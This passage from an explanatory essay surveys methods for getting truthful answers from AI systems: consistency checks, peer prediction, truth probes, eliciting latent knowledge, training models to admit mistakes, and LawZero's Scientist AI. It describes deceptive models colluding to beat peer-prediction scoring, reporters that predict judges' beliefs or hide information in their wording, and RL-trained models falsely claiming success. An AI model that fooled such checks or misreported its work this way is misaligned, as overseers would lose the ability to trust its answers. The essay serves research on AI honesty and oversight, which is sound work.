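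The developer still doesn't know which number is wrong. If Birch's chance should have been 30%, then 60% was right, and an AI that learned to remove the contradiction by cutting 60% to 50% would be replacing a correct answer with a wrong one.

A coherent set of false answers passes a consistency check. Suppose the council has already chosen Arden in private, and the oracle answers 5%, 2% and 7%. These add up correctly, and the oracle's answers to any further questions will also be consistent if all its answers describe the same imaginary contest. An oracle that has learned to predict its judge's beliefs will also pass if those beliefs are coherent.

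There is some evidence that AIs easily pick up coherent falsehoods. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors were random. In another, the wrong solutions applied the same false rule to every problem of a given type.

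He then measured the probability a model gave the correct solution as a share of the total it gave that solution and all the wrong ones his error generator could produce. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. Against random errors, the model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. Against the consistent false rule, it scored 48.8%, or 49.3% on problems where both solutions had the same length. So it modestly preferred correct solutions to random errors, but did not prefer them to solutions that followed the false rule.

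This is a single-author preprint about small models, and the result has an exception that Krestnikov can't fully explain. When a different false rule changed only the first multiplication in each problem, the correct solution got 55.6%.

### Predicting what other AIs will answer

Peer prediction compares answers from several AIs. Researchers first developed it to get honest answers from people in crowdsourcing projects where nobody had an answer key. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several AIs answer the same question, and other AIs, called experts, predict those answers. An AI scores well if reading its answer helps the experts predict what the others said. If $A_s$ is the answer being scored, $A_t$ is another AI's answer and $j$ is an expert, the score is

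$$\sum_t \sum_j \big[\log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t)\big]$$

For example, an expert might think there is a 20% chance that the second AI will give a particular answer. If reading the first AI's answer raises this to 50%, the first AI scores $\log(0.5/0.2) \approx 0.92$. If reading it lowers the chance to 10%, the first AI scores about $-0.69$. A proper scoring rule gives the experts a reason to report their real probabilities.

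Honesty is an equilibrium if all the participants and experts share a prior, meaning that before seeing their own answers, they agree on how likely each combination of answers is. No AI then expects to gain by lying while the others are honest, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward. But another equilibrium could give the same reward. For example, if all the AIs swapped "yes" and "no" and the experts knew this, their answers would predict one another just as well. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version of the result for AIs with different priors, which requires large and varied groups of participants and experts.

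The theorem covers an AI's honesty about its own answer, so it doesn't protect against an error the AIs share. Suppose most AIs have read that the village bridge opened in 1871, and one has found evidence for the true date, 1874. An expert thinks there is a 60% chance that another AI will say "1871". Reading an answer of "1871" raises this to 80%, and reading "1874" lowers it to 40%. The wrong answer scores 0.29 and the right one scores −0.41. The better-informed AI might still score higher by explaining that most texts give the year construction began, which would help the expert predict the others' mistake. Qiu and colleagues rely on this kind of advantage, and they score the full reasoning as well as the final answer.

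In the main training experiment, researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, without using the answer key. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters. Training on ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

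Small experts were often better than large ones, probably because they couldn't solve the problems themselves and had to rely on the answer they read. A deceptive answer therefore harmed their predictions more and earned a lower score. In a separate test on individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. An ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24.

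The method also works much better in some subjects than in others. Qiu and colleagues compared average scores with average accuracy across topics and found correlations of 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology. The correlation was only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. This is a serious weakness because people would often ask such a system about general knowledge.

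Deceptive AIs can also outnumber honest ones. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deception earned more than honesty when at least two participants were deceptive. A smaller expert resisted this better, but there is no general guarantee against collusion. Copies of one model seem especially risky, because training that teaches one copy to deceive could teach the others too.

### Looking for truth inside the model

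A language model turns each statement it reads into long lists of numbers. Researchers collect these numbers for statements they know to be true or false, then look for a direction that separates the two groups, which is a weighted sum of the numbers that is higher for true statements than for false ones. A tool that reads the model this way is called a probe.

Negation makes the search harder. *Social Priors* (2026) uses a method that treats the numbers for a statement as

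$$\mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau\,p\,t_P$$

where $\mu$ is an average, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. $t_G$ is the general truth direction, and $t_P$ is a second direction whose effect reverses under negation. A probe trained only on ordinary statements would find $t_G+t_P$. On negated statements, the true ones differ from the false ones along $t_G-t_P$. If the two directions are at right angles, with lengths 1 and 2, the product of the sum and the difference is $1-4=-3$. The probe would then score false negations above true ones. The researchers therefore trained on statements about cities and Spanish words together with their negations.

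The probe was tested inside 15 models on 200 new statements. In the median model, a random true statement scored higher than a random false one 96% of the time. But with the threshold set to pass only 1% of false statements, the probe passed only 50% of the true ones. If an oracle gave 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, a filter this strict would pass about 400 right answers and 2 wrong ones. Someone willing to lose half the right answers would be well protected against wrong ones, provided that a probe trained on statements about cities worked equally well on hard questions.

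Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, give one reason to doubt the probe. When they placed other sentences before a statement, the probe's output often changed even though those sentences shouldn't have affected the statement's truth.

A deeper problem is that the probe may have found what people believe rather than what is true. For facts about capital cities, the two give the same labels, so a probe trained on such facts could have learned either one.

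The way a truth direction forms could make this worse. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) starts from the idea that true statements tend to appear together in text. If a document has been right so far, its next claim is probably right too, so a model can predict text better by tracking whether the document is reliable. But shared falsehoods also appear together. A book of folklore that says broken mirrors bring bad luck is likely to contain other superstitions, and a model could learn to recognise folklore without learning that it is false.

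Even a perfect reading of a model's beliefs would repeat the model's mistakes. *Social Priors* trained models to hold one description of the world true and three rivals false. A perfect probe of such a model would report the description the model had learned, whether or not that description was accurate.

### Proposals for eliciting latent knowledge

A probe is a simple kind of reporter, like the one that answers questions about the diamond in the vault. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several ways to train a reporter to say what the AI knows. For each one, they looked for a plausible case where the reporter would still predict the judge's beliefs:

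- *Penalise complicated reporters.* Imitating a whole person seems more complicated than looking something up. But if the AI's concepts are very unlike ours, translating them could be more complicated still. The AI may also contain a model of people already, which the reporter could reuse.
- *Penalise slow reporters.* Working out what someone would conclude takes time. But translation may take longer as the AI's model of the world becomes more detailed, while the person it has to imitate stays the same.
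- *Hide the camera image from the reporter.* What the judge believes about the diamond depends on this image. But if the AI knows that the thief has put a picture in front of the camera, the reporter can work out what the judge will see.
- *Reward reporters whose answers help a second AI make predictions.* "The diamond is gone" is more useful than a false "yes". But the reporter could give the false answer and hide the useful information in its choice of words.

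These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not how often it would. A developer might reasonably use a method that works on most models, especially alongside other checks. Using it as the only safeguard on a very capable AI would be much riskier, because the failures would be on questions where nobody could notice them.

### Asking the AI to admit its mistakes

An AI sometimes has evidence that its own answer is wrong. For example, it might have checked a calculation and found that it didn't work. Asking it to say so takes little effort, and an honest admission would help even a judge who couldn't have found the mistake.

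Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, tested whether this behaviour survives reinforcement learning. Their main task was Countdown, in which a model combines four numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 4 and 6 and a target of 24, one solution is $6 \times 4 \times (3-2)$. They started with a small model that had already learned to report its failures, then rewarded it only for correct solutions. They ran the same training 20 times with different random seeds.

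The 20 resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. When they didn't admit a failure, they either stopped without comment or presented the wrong answer as correct. They falsely claimed success in 9–28% of failed attempts.

Tiny differences in training greatly changed the admission rate. In one test, the researchers changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which altered the rounding, and the rate ranged from 19% to 85%. In another, they restarted training ten times from the same halfway point and got rates from 11% to 88%. A developer who measured honesty in one version of a model could therefore be badly wrong about the next version's honesty, even if both were equally good at the task.

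A model may detect its mistake without admitting it. In the main experiment, adding the paragraph break that normally came before an admission made admissions more frequent. With the break in place, also telling the model that a checker had found its answer wrong did not make admissions more consistent. So part of the difficulty was in starting the admission.

A penalty for drifting from the original model, applied only to failed attempts in the correct format, cut the standard deviation of the admission rate from 19 points to 9. The small models lost some accuracy, but in a larger model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy rose by about 7 points and false claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures. In smaller tests, the admission rates of models from the Gemma and Phi families varied much less to begin with.

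A developer could also reward admissions directly. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which this worked, but in their own experiments, rewards couldn't restore admissions that a model had stopped producing altogether. Rewards also can't get an AI to admit a mistake it hasn't noticed. And to reward an admission, the developer has to know that the answer failed, so on hard questions they would again need a judge.

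### Training on who said what

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, wants to avoid rewarding AI for approval altogether. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI. The core of Scientist AI is the Predictor, which assigns probabilities to statements.

An ordinary language model learns to continue text, so it learns to write what people write. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a different way to prepare the training data. Measurements, the results of running code, and mathematical proofs go in as facts. Almost everything else goes in as a record that a particular source made a claim at a particular time. "The drug works" becomes "Dr Ames wrote in March that the drug works", which is true even if the drug doesn't work. The model trained on this data, called the Predictor, has to estimate whether the claim itself is true.

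Suppose it starts with a 50% chance that the drug works. Three doctors each say it does, and each would say so 90% of the time if it worked and 60% of the time if it didn't. If their judgments are independent, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.9^3}{0.9^3+0.6^3} \approx 77\%$$

If all three copied the same press release, they count as one source and the probability is 60%. A model that just imitated the doctors would output that the drug works.

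The same reasoning should help against sycophancy, because a user who writes "I think the answer is X" has established only that they wrote it. But the Predictor can still misjudge how reliable its sources are. If it assigned only a 10% chance to a doctor recommending a useless drug, three independent recommendations would raise the probability that the drug works to 99.9%. A shared bias that left no trace in the data would therefore mislead it.

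A second component, the Explainer, suggests hypotheses that might explain what people said. One of them is always that the claim is true. The Predictor gives each hypothesis a probability, and these probabilities contribute to the final answer. This is meant to help with latent knowledge, since people can read the hypotheses and ask the system about facts directly. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* calls this only a partial solution, because the system could still have knowledge that it never puts into words.

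What happens after someone reads a prediction also has no effect on training. The Predictor trains on a fixed set of data, so it can't be rewarded for making its own forecasts come true.

Once the system is in use, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the chance that releasing an answer would cause harm. For example, a user might ask whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. If the Predictor estimates a 30% chance that releasing the answer would cause serious harm, the system returns "noprediction".

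LawZero published its formal safety argument in July 2026. The main result is a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

The possible Predictors can be grouped by how well they meet the training objective, before training has favoured some over others. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the factor by which training could increase that share. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both are small because serious harm would require many coordinated wrong answers, and training never rewards such coordination. The result doesn't cover mistakes caused by missing data, or people who misuse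 accurate predictions.

The case for accuracy depends on assumptions that still need testing. Outside science, nearly all the training data would be records of what people said, so the Predictor might learn to treat "X is true" as "people like this would accept X". The paper argues that one underlying fact usually explains many people's statements more simply than a separate explanation for each. Krestnikov's results are a reason for caution, since his models were no more likely to predict the truth than an equally regular falsehood. However, he trained ordinary text predictors, so the result may not apply to this design.

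LawZero also has to show that the system works in practice. The July paper sets requirements for turning raw text into records of who said what, but doesn't provide a finished method. LawZero says its assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as something researchers were building.

According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, critics' two main objections to the plan are that it may be less sound in practice than in theory, and that it may arrive too late to matter because other AIs are improving so quickly. Wiblin also doubted Bengio's suggestion that Scientist AI might be more capable than current systems, since AI companies would then have good reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that competition keeps the companies focused on small changes to their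 existing methods, and that he hadn't yet published the mathematics.

Lack of money is part of the timing problem. LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors by the time of the interview, and a full-scale model would cost billions. In September, Canada and Germany promised C$300 million for researchers and computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. That should pay for much larger experiments, but not for a model as large as the leading companies' systems.
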